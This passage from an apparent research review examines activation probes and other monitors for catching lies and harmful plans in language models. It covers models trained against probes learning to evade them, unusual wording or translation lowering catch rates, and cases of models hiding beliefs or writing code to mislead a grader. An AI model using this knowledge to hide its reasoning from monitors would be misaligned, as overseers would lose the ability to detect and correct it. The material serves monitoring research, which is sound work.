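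The probe worked much less well when its training data differed from the data used to train the model. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, a probe trained on matching data and set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful replies for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Probes trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and at least 43% for Qwen. Even training the probe on short replies written by other AI models could make it flag more than half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own truthful replies. In these cases the mismatch mainly caused false alarms, and the probes missed lies at about the same rate as the matching probe.

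### Limits on how far a model may change

Both studies limited how far the model could move from its reference version, the copy that reinforcement learning started from. They measured the distance by the KL divergence,

KL = average of log( P_new(reply) / P_ref(reply) ),

where P_new and P_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give a reply, and the average runs over replies that the trained model writes. Cundy and Gleave subtracted β times this divergence from the reward. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. With a probe that caught about 90%, β made much less difference.

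At a very low β, every reply followed one stilted template, while at the default setting the replies were varied and fluent. The template is the closest these experiments come to showing pressure from a probe producing odd language. But it might instead have exploited some other quirk of the reward model, which also becomes less reliable when training pushes hard against it. In the scaling study, which kept the divergence near 0.15, an AI judge found few strange tokens in the Llama models' replies. The smallest Qwen model began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", but many of those replies were true.

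A limit on KL divergence from a reference model restricts how often a trained model can use unusual wording. Suppose the reference model uses some register in one reply out of 10,000. A trained model that used it in every reply would have a divergence of about log(10,000), or 9.2. If the developer caps the divergence of a whole reply at 0.15, the trained model can use the register in at most about 3% of replies.

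But if the cap is an average per token, the total allowance grows with the length of the text and reaches 9.2 after about 60 tokens. Most of the allowance a model uses goes to switching into the register, because a model that has started writing in one tends to continue. A cap that looks strict for short replies could therefore be loose for a chain of thought with thousands of tokens.

In another 2026 study from FAR.AI, Taufeeque and colleagues put deception probes directly into the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that this could also teach models to evade the probe, but that a strong enough KL limit or a large enough penalty prevented it. As the coding example shows, a larger penalty can help because it lowers the catch rate needed to discourage cheating, but it can't help against wording that the probe misses completely.

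### Should monitors stay out of training?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, recommends that developers "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", other things being equal. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also treats reasoning monitors as one layer of defence among several. The argument for keeping activation probes out of training is similar. Once a developer has trained a model against a probe, a low score could mean that the model is honest or that it has learned to evade the probe, and the developer can't tell which from the score.

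Others think developers should be more willing to use such signals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect indicators of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour, but accepts that it also partly favours hidden misbehaviour. Cundy and Gleave report results that support this view under certain conditions. They recommend a probe that catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, a training method with little exploration, a strong limit on how far the model can move from an honest reference model, and separate monitors that are not used in training.

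These conditions are hard to meet when training a capable model to reason. Developers use reinforcement learning for this training, which depends on exploration, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers increasingly use weak KL penalties for it. Neither of the preference-learning studies tested reasoning models. The lies in their data also contradicted the conversation, so Hollinsworth and colleagues expect text monitors to detect them better than probes do.

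Unusual wording could also lower the probe's catch rate, and a high catch rate is the condition that matters most. In the bell-curve example, a change of register cut the catch rate to 75%, roughly the level at which Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models became deceptive. A developer who tested the probe only on ordinary prose would not see the drop.

Separate monitors would provide a check but not a guarantee, because fine-tuning can produce models that hide concepts even from probes that weren't used in training. A developer would have more reason to trust the check if it also included other evidence, such as the model's actions, and a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the probe.

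For now, the evidence favours keeping activation probes out of the reward for reasoning. Using a probe to label short replies is easier to justify, provided that the developer trains it on the model's own writing, limits how far the model can change and keeps other monitors in reserve. The developer should still measure the catch rate again after training, because the trained model may write differently from the model whose writing was used to train the probe.

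## Can probes be made to withstand unusual text?

Developers can change a probe's training data, which activations it uses and how it combines them, even though they can't dictate how a model words its reasoning. Researchers have tested these changes mostly on new subjects, longer inputs and new kinds of deception. Far fewer tests involve unusual wording, so the argument that a change would help with it often relies on how the change works as well as on test results.

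### Broader training data

After training on a few styles, Kumar's deception probes worked almost perfectly on styles they had never met. The toy probe, which gave register a weight of −1, helps explain why. Suppose that features vary independently and that each follows a bell curve of the same width in harmful and harmless examples. The best weight for a feature is then

weight = (harmful average − harmless average) / variance within each class.

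In ordinary prose, r hardly varies. If its variance is 0.1 and the harmful examples happen to average 0.1 lower than the harmless ones, r gets a weight of −0.1/0.1 = −1, so a text with r = 2.5 lowers z by 2.5. A developer who rewrites both kinds of example in many styles might raise the variance to 2. The same accidental difference then gives a weight of −0.1/2 = −0.05, and the same text lowers z by only 0.125. But both classes have to appear in every style, because if only the harmful examples used slang, the probe would learn to flag slang.

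Training a probe on varied text can stop it from relying on register, but it can't strengthen a signal that the model represents weakly. The probe also can't learn a direction that is absent from its training examples. Styles of English share most of their words and grammar, so a model probably represents a lie in much the same way in all of them. But if the model represents harmfulness in Amharic partly along a separate direction, examples in pirate English, or even in French, may reveal little about that direction.

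Li and colleagues retrained a harmfulness probe on ten languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Georgian, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each. Mean AUROC across four models fell by 0.006. Of the 40 combinations of model and language, 19 improved and 21 got worse, about what noise would produce. At first glance, this suggests that multilingual training fails.

But the test set could hardly have shown an improvement. It consisted of the mixed-language requests on which the original probe had already scored close to chance. Even on the English portion, which presumably had no second language mixed in, that probe scored only 0.47–0.58. Elsewhere in the study, probes for harmful requests reached 0.95–1.00 on the same four models. A lack of foreign-language training data can't explain a failure in English, so adding languages was unlikely to fix it.

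The labels are a more plausible cause. They came from another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, and if they didn't match how harmful the requests were, no harmfulness probe could have scored well. The result therefore gives almost no evidence about whether multilingual training works.

Datta and colleagues' detectors for wrong answers provide better evidence, because the detectors worked in English and adding other languages to their training data closed most of the gap. Multilingual training will probably help most in the languages it includes. For other languages, a developer would have to test the probe and perhaps reset its threshold.

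### Choosing which directions a probe reads

A developer may have no examples of the register a model will eventually use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to make a probe more general without new examples by restricting the directions it could use.

They trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on roleplaying replies and tested them on other kinds of deception. They first applied principal component analysis, which finds mutually perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each, and kept the top 100.

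A probe trained on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. When Yoo and Skapars trained probes directly on those tasks using only the 100 components, AUROC rose to 0.936 and 0.869. So the components contained the necessary information, but the roleplaying probe had learned the wrong combination of them.

To find out how much a better selection could help, they used labelled examples from each new task to pick components one at a time, but still fitted the probe's weights on roleplaying alone. About 15 components were enough for the probe to perform almost as well as one trained on the task itself.

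A developer facing an unknown task wouldn't have those labels, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model select the components. For each component, the language model received the eight roleplaying replies with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how well that contrast would apply in other settings. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs.

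| Directions available to the probe | AUROC, insider trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's selection closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows on insider trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. On a third task, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room to improve. Keeping the components that the roleplaying probe weighted most heavily did not help, presumably because many of them reflected peculiarities of the roleplaying data.

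Even with the larger gain, the monitor would be weak. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, increasing AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 would raise the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate from about 6% to 26%. On sandbagging, the catch rate would rise only from about 3% to 4%. Yoo and Skapars also used only one model and one training set.

Their method could help with unusual wording if one of the components reflected formality or spelling, because the language model could then reject it. But principal component analysis can find only variation in the training data. If every roleplaying reply is in ordinary prose, there may be no spelling component for the language model to reject, and a component that tracks lying in ordinary prose might still shift when the spelling changes. Yoo and Skapars didn't test for this, but a developer could do so by rewriting the same replies in several registers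 and seeing which components change.

### Choosing the training instructions

The Apollo probe was trained on short factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this setup matter by training 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, statements, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three accounted for more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

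Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Probes trained with the standard instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised this to 0.721, and using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies told under pressure, where AUROC rose from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.697.

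The score of 0.797 is a ceiling, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the test results. This also favors probes that scored well by chance. The researchers suggest that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use probes matched to those. Running many probes together would catch more kinds of lie but also raise more false alarms. If 16 probes each independently flagged 1% of harmless replies, together they would flag about 15%.

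Cooney and colleagues tried these more varied training sets on a wide range of models and found no benefit. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, fell slightly from 0.84 to 0.81.

The choice of factual statements for training made little difference on replies from ordinary deception datasets, even though some of the training sets used unusual structures such as if-else constructions. None of the test replies were in an odd register, where training on varied statements could still matter a great deal.

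### Pooling over a million tokens

A probe's performance can depend heavily on how it combines tokens. In Google's work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained cyberattack probes on fairly short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of code. A linear probe that took the mean over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks.

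The cause is dilution. A request of 1,000 tokens makes up about 0.1% of a prompt that long, so it barely changes the mean. Attention probes should cope better because they learn to give important tokens more weight. For one attention head, the score is

score = Σ aⱼ vⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it, vⱼ is the score for that token, and q is a learned vector that determines the token's weight aⱼ. Suppose a prompt has 100 harmful tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. They supply 99% of the total weight if the prompt is 1,000 tokens long, but only about 10% if it is 900,000 tokens long. Google's attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

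MultiMax, one of Google's new designs, uses only the highest-scoring token for each head, so harmless text can't dilute the score. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Google therefore chose a compromise for further tests, a probe that computes the attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. A harmful passage then needs to dominate only one window, and a single odd token is less likely to set off an alarm.

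| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Ten-token windows with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than using ten-token windows, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search system, produced designs similar to MultiMax after trying about 2,500 probes, which supports the idea that dilution was the main problem.

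Better pooling solved the problem of length but helped much less when attacks were reworded. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as narratives, and used an automated check to confirm that the rewrites still produced harmful replies. The new ten-token probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, compared with 43% for the ordinary attention probe and 48% for the linear probe. All three had missed between 9% and 14% of the short attacks in their original form.

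The ten-token probe should still improve on a mean when a model spreads its reasoning over many tokens of filler or broken spelling. But a window of ten tokens covers less content when each word takes more tokens. Qwen's tokenizer, for example, needs about eight tokens in Telugu for every word of the English original, so a ten-token window would hold the equivalent of little more than one English word. Each activation also carries information from earlier text, which may make up for some of this. Kramár and colleagues tested only what users typed, so they didn't measure how any of these designs perform on a model's reasoning.

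Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with a more expensive language-model classifier in a cascade. The cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and otherwise passes the text to the language model. A cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of inputs made fewer errors than either classifier alone. They also report that a cascade can make fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

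A cascade could catch harmful text if its unusual wording lowers the probe's score moderately, but not if it lowers the score a lot. In the toy example, a register with r = 2.5 lowers a harmful passage's score from 0.88 to 0.38. If the cascade sends everything scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to the language model, it will send this passage. With r = 4, the score falls to 0.12, so the probe passes the text without sending it to the language model.

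### Asking the model a fixed question

A monitor can add text of its own instead of reading activations at whatever text the model wrote. With a follow-up probe, for example, the developer asks a standard question after the model replies, and the probe reads the activation at the model's answer. Cooney and colleagues used the question "did you lie in the last message?"

To train the probe, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in, and instructed them to answer honestly, to lie and later confess, or to lie and later deny it. When then asked whether it lied, an honest model and a model that denies its lie both answer "no", so a probe can't separate them by the answer alone and has to find some other difference in the activations.

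Cooney and colleagues compared this probe with the Apollo probe and with an older detector that uses the probabilities of a model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. They tested the detectors on two kinds of lie. In the first, models followed instructions to give false answers to trivia questions they could answer correctly. In the second, models hid something the researchers had trained them to hide. One model, for example, treats the user as female, choosing feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

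A model trained to say something false might come to represent it as true, and then it wouldn't be lying. The researchers therefore kept only training examples in which the written reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also tested several of the models on new tasks. The two models based on Qwen 3.6 27B that held a belief about the user's gender acted on it in an average of 78% of unfamiliar cases.

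All three detectors did much worse on the trained lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates how well text monitors work, because the researchers had selected training examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning.

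The follow-up probe had the best balanced accuracy of the three on trained lies, but it tied with the Apollo probe on AUROC. The difference in balanced accuracy probably came from the thresholds. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68. The follow-up probe came close to that limit, while the Apollo probe, at 0.52, was nearly at chance. Both thresholds were set on ordinary Alpaca replies, but the follow-up probe's threshold seems to have worked much better on the new data.

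That kind of stability would be useful if unusual wording mainly shifts scores up or down. There is also reason to expect a fixed question to help, because the probe always reads a short answer to the same question rather than a misspelt word or a fragment of mixed languages. In David and colleagues' experiments, placing a fixed passage after a misspelt message removed most of the loss from typos.

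But activations can change even when the text is fixed, because attention still brings in information from the oddly worded reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues' monitor scores drifted even when the sentence stayed the same. The detector that uses unrelated questions also relies on a standard set, yet its AUROC fell the most. A model might even answer the follow-up question in the odd register, which would put unfamiliar text where the probe reads. Cooney and colleagues didn't vary the register or train any model to evade the detectors, so the advantage remains a hypothesis.

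The choice of question limits what a follow-up probe can monitor. Asking about lies makes sense when a reply may be deceptive, but a model that openly plans something harmful in its reasoning has not necessarily lied. The question also comes after the message, so the probe can't be used to interrupt a plan partway through unless the developer pauses the model and asks earlier. The developer could ask the question in a copy of the conversation to avoid affecting the rest of the reasoning, though this takes some extra computation each time.

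### Describing activations in words

A probe gives a score for one property that its developer chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a reader that writes a description of an activation instead. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that start as copies of the one under study. One receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

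share explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation h, and h̄ is the average activation. The share is 0 if the second model always returns the average and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. Anthropic's versions for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to make sense, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on readable summaries. When they later paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions were only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the meaning of the text.

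These descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to build a probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the language well before the model switched to it, as if the model represented the user as a native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. In another case, a model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and wrote a line of code declaring that it had used none. The descriptions presented that line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written text never mentioned a grader.

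Such a reader might cope with unusual text better than a probe, because it is a full language model trained on many languages and styles, and it writes its description in English whatever the original looked like. Fang and Marks also recovered English words from enciphered reasoning, which is encouraging. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test their reader on illegible or deliberately odd reasoning. If the wording has weakened the model's representation of a plan, the reader may have little to describe and could make up something plausible instead.

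It already invents details on ordinary text. For instance, its description of a passage about a Korean dynasty might mention a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Its claims about general themes are more reliable than its specific claims, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. These clues can help a person investigating one transcript, but they are harder to turn into an automatic alarm with a known false-positive rate.

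The computation required is another obstacle. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 10,000-token chain of thought would take about five million. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer texts in full. Sampling takes less computation but can miss short passages. If 50 tokens in a text of 5,000 reveal a plan, a random sample of 50 tokens misses all of them about 60% of the time. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model sometimes wrote that it might be under evaluation, but reading descriptions of 50 random tokens revealed this less often than reading the text itself.

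Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but judges the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because they are expensive to run and invent details, they are better suited to examining selected passages than to screening everything. If a probe selects those passages, though, the tools may never examine a passage whose wording has lowered its probe score.

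## Can unusual text itself be treated as a warning?

Wording that confuses a probe usually differs a lot from the probe's training data. A developer could look for that difference and treat it as a reason to check the text more closely. They would need a good record of normal text or activations, but no examples of the unusual language.

In the toy example, a register with r = 4 lowered the probe's score for a harmful passage to 0.12, and a cascade passed the text without further checks. But if r has a variance of 0.1 in ordinary prose, that passage lies more than 12 standard deviations from normal. A detector of unfamiliar text would therefore easily flag the passage because of the same change that hid it from the probe.

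### Four kinds of detector

Perplexity is the simplest measure. The developer runs the text through a language model and flags it if the tokens are hard to predict. A model's own jargon may be predictable to that model, so a separate model that has seen only ordinary text should be better at detecting it. Repetitive text can also go unflagged. Once o3 had written "illusions" several times, the next "illusions" was probably easy to predict. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) notes that researchers who judge generated text by perplexity typically also check its entropy, which is low when a few tokens keep recurring.

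A language identifier is a small classifier that estimates which language a passage is in. It takes little compute, and a developer can compare the result with the language of the prompt. But it would miss odd uses of English words, such as o3's "marinade", and a single foreign word provides little text to classify.

A language model can also grade how readable the reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0, for gibberish, to 4, for text the user can follow easily. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave ordinary chains of thought nearly full marks. Scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum when the researchers encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense, switched language every few words or imitated the odd style of some reasoning models.

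Emmons and colleagues then graded five models on hard questions the models had answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.2%, although Jozdien's study had found it nearly as illegible as R1-Zero. The studies used different scales, and excluding wrong answers may have removed some of R1's most confused reasoning. Still, two reasonable graders can disagree about the same model, so a developer has to check what a particular grader responds to.

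*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers publish average legibility scores on a scale like this one. Google already does, while Anthropic and OpenAI define and measure legibility differently. An average can reveal gradual drift, but it would not reveal rare cases. If ten chains of thought in a million dropped from 4 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.00004.

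The remaining detector works on activations. The developer records them on ordinary text and calculates their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are related. The score of a new activation h is its Mahalanobis distance,

distance = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

If activations vary independently along each direction, the squared distance is the sum of (shift / standard deviation)² over all directions. A shift of 3 adds 0.09 in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but 36 where it is 0.5. Unlike a linear probe's score, the distance also changes when activations move perpendicular to w. It can detect changes that the probe misses, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

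### The MOOD benchmark

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors help a monitor catch kinds of failure that are missing from its training data. The training data of existing safety classifiers already covers most known failures, so the researchers trained their own on a narrow dataset of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, which excluded the failures they planned to test. They call these classifiers guard models and the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

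They combined each guard model with a detector by adding the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't lower the catch rate on familiar unsafe conversations, so they didn't need examples of the new failures. They measured perplexity with a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations, and distance using the guard model's activation at the last token.

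The table shows catch rates for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B. Each column uses a threshold that flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Inventing a tool or hiding a tool's error | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Using tools secretly | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
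| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Adding both detectors raised the average by about eight percentage points. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, from 38.8% to 45.7%, because they also count familiar unsafe conversations. The gains were large for jailbreaks and scheming, but the monitors still missed nearly all the tool deception and insecure code. Feng and colleagues found that only a few tokens in the tool conversations were surprising, so averaging over the whole text diluted the signal, much as it does for a probe that takes the mean.

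The gain also varied between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard model combined with both detectors caught an average of 29.9% of the new failures, slightly more than the 28.5% that a 32-billion-parameter guard model caught alone. Adding both detectors to Gemma 2 27B raised its average only from 32.9% to 33.3%, possibly because the researchers had not tuned that model's training.

More varied training data was an unreliable substitute. When Feng and colleagues also trained a Gemma 2 2B guard model on the other six kinds of failure, it caught 70% of the scheming, while the pooled alarms of guard models each trained on one extra kind caught only 36%. For jailbreaks, the broadly trained model caught 44% and the pooled alarms caught 46%, so training on the other kinds together gave no extra benefit.

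These seven sets contain unusual behaviour, mostly in ordinary wording. They show that detecting unfamiliar cases can help with failures nobody anticipated, but they don't measure how often this detection would catch a familiar kind of plan written in unusual language. The guard models are also full fine-tuned language models, not small probes.

### Gibberish prompts and unusual activations

Automated search can produce prompts that look like gibberish but make a model respond much as it would to a normal prompt. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple probes to distinguish these prompts from normal ones using the activation at the last token. The probes were highly accurate even when they used only a few of the activation's values. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* suggests using this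 signal to detect suspicious prompts before the model finishes its reply.

But the probes had trained on labelled examples of these prompts, which also contained more rare tokens than normal prompts. A developer wouldn't have labelled examples of a style of writing that a model hadn't yet adopted. The same method was close to chance at separating normal prompts from randomly generated ones. If the random prompts were strings of random tokens, the probes had learned to detect something specific to optimised prompts that might not appear in other strange text.

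The research group EleutherAI tested detectors fitted only to normal activations. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions accurately when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a flawed rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. It fitted the detectors to activations from easy questions answered accurately, then tested whether they could detect the flawed behaviour on hard questions with new names.

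Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.87 across ten datasets. It reached at least 0.988 on seven of them, so the other three averaged about 0.6. One of these three was a set of science questions where the answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. This harmless difference probably made the flawed behaviour hard to detect. Another method reached 0.94 when given a batch of unlabelled test examples, so a developer who can analyse traffic afterwards may do better than one who needs an immediate alarm.

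The choice of activations matters too. In MOOD, computing distances from the original Gemma model instead of the guard model, using the last token in both cases, raised the average catch rate on the seven failures only from 31.3% to 32.1%. But *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, by Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, found that the method's performance on vision models changed substantially with the model's training. A developer therefore has to test the distance on the particular model and layer that the monitor uses.

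### A fluent translation

Fluent translations are the hardest case for a detector of strange text because they read like normal writing. Haller and colleagues found that translating statements into French or Spanish weakened truth probes without measurably raising perplexity.

Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. At the usual threshold, the guard model combined with perplexity flagged 10.9% of them, while the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Mahalanobis distance clearly responded to the change of language, although French might be closer to English and harder to detect.

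The guard model alone flagged none. If its scores had been as high in Swahili as in English, it would have flagged about five, and the chance of flagging none would have been below 1%. Its scores were probably lower in Swahili, so it might also miss harmful Swahili conversations. Feng and colleagues didn't test any.

Some detectors would respond differently if the user had also written in Swahili:

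| Detector | English prompt, Swahili reasoning | Swahili prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probably not, in most cases | Probably not, in most cases |
| Language identification | Yes | Only if the developer expects English |
| Google's legibility grade | Yes, it should give a 0 | No, it could give a 4 |
| Distance from English activations | Yes | Yes |

Google's grade falls when the reasoning is translated out of the prompt's language, because its rules require the reasoning to be in that language. A grader that checked only whether the text made sense would give a fluent translation full marks.

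Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's data cut its false alarm rate in Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% and left the average catch rate on unsafe conversations unchanged. But the detector would probably also stop flagging harmful Swahili as unusual, so catching it would depend on the guard model, which may be weak in Swahili.

Identifying the language is useful even when the language isn't suspicious. For Swahili text, for example, the developer can use a probe trained on Swahili or a threshold chosen for that language, instead of raising an alarm.

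### Nine real cases among 10,000 alarms

Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if concealment is rare. Suppose a developer collects a million reasoning traces, ten of which conceal something harmful in unusual wording. A detector that catches 90% of the concealing traces with a 1% false-positive rate would flag nine of the ten, but also about 10,000 harmless traces. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 830 hours to check them all. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%.

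Multilingual users make false alarms more common. Suppose 5% of the traces are harmless but written in languages missing from the detector's normal data, and the detector flags 98.4% of them, as in the Swahili test. Those traces would add about 49,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 6,500 would be real.

Harmless reasoning can also be strange without a change of language, as in R1 and o3. It tends to become less legible on harder questions, so false alarms would concentrate on difficult tasks. A developer can't ignore those tasks, because they are also the ones where a model is most likely to need written reasoning to carry out a harmful plan.

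### A cheap filter and a stronger reader

An alarm can go to a language model before it goes to a person, as in Google's cascade. If the language model catches 90% of the nine remaining cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless traces, about eight real cases and 100 false alarms are left. People could check those in about nine hours.

The calculation holds only if the oddities that triggered the first alarm don't also mislead the reader. If the reader flags 10% of the harmless traces because they look strange, 1,000 false alarms remain. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors and found a consistent trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, so a developer can't assume a reader will do well on both.

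McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation a layered monitor can save in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They built probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language-model reader caught 55%, so neither was reliable alone.

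They ranked conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the middle to a language model, and averaged the two scores. This often worked as well as the language model alone, at a third to half of the cost. With one fine-tuned model, reading only the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain worked as well as reading them all. Some combinations did better than either monitor alone, which suggests that the two monitors made different mistakes.

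But their rule wouldn't suit a search for rare concealment. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking was near the boundary between the two classes. If only ten traces in a million are harmful, the middle consists of ordinary harmless ones. A developer would instead need to send the traces with the highest probe scores. They would also need to send any whose text or activations look unfamiliar, because unusual wording may have lowered those traces' scores.

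### Rewriting the reasoning in plain English

The second reader may also struggle with the strange text. To help with this, a separate language model could first paraphrase or translate the reasoning into plain English. The developer could then give the result to a text monitor, or run it through the original model and apply the usual probe, since the new text would be more like the probe's training data. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI published "plain-language interpretations" beside agents' original reasoning in a report on misaligned activity, presumably because the originals were hard to follow.

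Rewriting can lose the content that matters. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes reasoning that uses concepts with no straightforward translation, and ordinary-looking text with a second meaning hidden in its choice of words. A paraphrase of such text could look harmless because it omits the hidden meaning. The rewriting model could also turn gibberish into a sensible plan that the original didn't contain.

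A paraphrase test can partly check whether the plain version kept what mattered. The developer has the original model continue from the plain version and from the original text, then compares its accuracy. Lower accuracy with the plain version suggests that the rewriting lost something the model was using. But if a model can solve the problem without written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra often can, its accuracy may stay the same even if the paraphrase is poor. The test could also miss the loss of a remark about motives if the model didn't need that remark for its answer.

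Even an accurate paraphrase may not be enough for a weak monitor to check a model's reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* reports that on maths problems, weaker monitors could check reasoning more reliably when it came from models that wrote more legibly. On graduate-level science questions, though, monitors also lacked the facts they needed to verify the reasoning, and paraphrasing it into plain English can't supply those facts.

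Compute is another limit, because rewriting every trace would mean generating roughly as much text as the original models wrote. Rewriting only the flagged 1% would take far less compute, but it would still take time, so it suits later review better than stopping an agent before its next action.

A probe run on a paraphrase may also miss information, because it measures the activations the model produces while reading the paraphrase rather than those it produced while writing the original. The activations from reading can reveal a plan that appears in the text, but they may lack anything the model computed without writing it down, so a probe on a paraphrase is closer to a text monitor.

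Fang and Marks avoided this problem by starting from the writer's own activations. For a known language, a developer could also shift or map the writer's activations towards the English ones, as Xiao and colleagues did. Both approaches preserve information that rewriting the text could lose, but they work only if the developer can recover how the unusual register relates to ordinary English.

### Requiring legible reasoning during training

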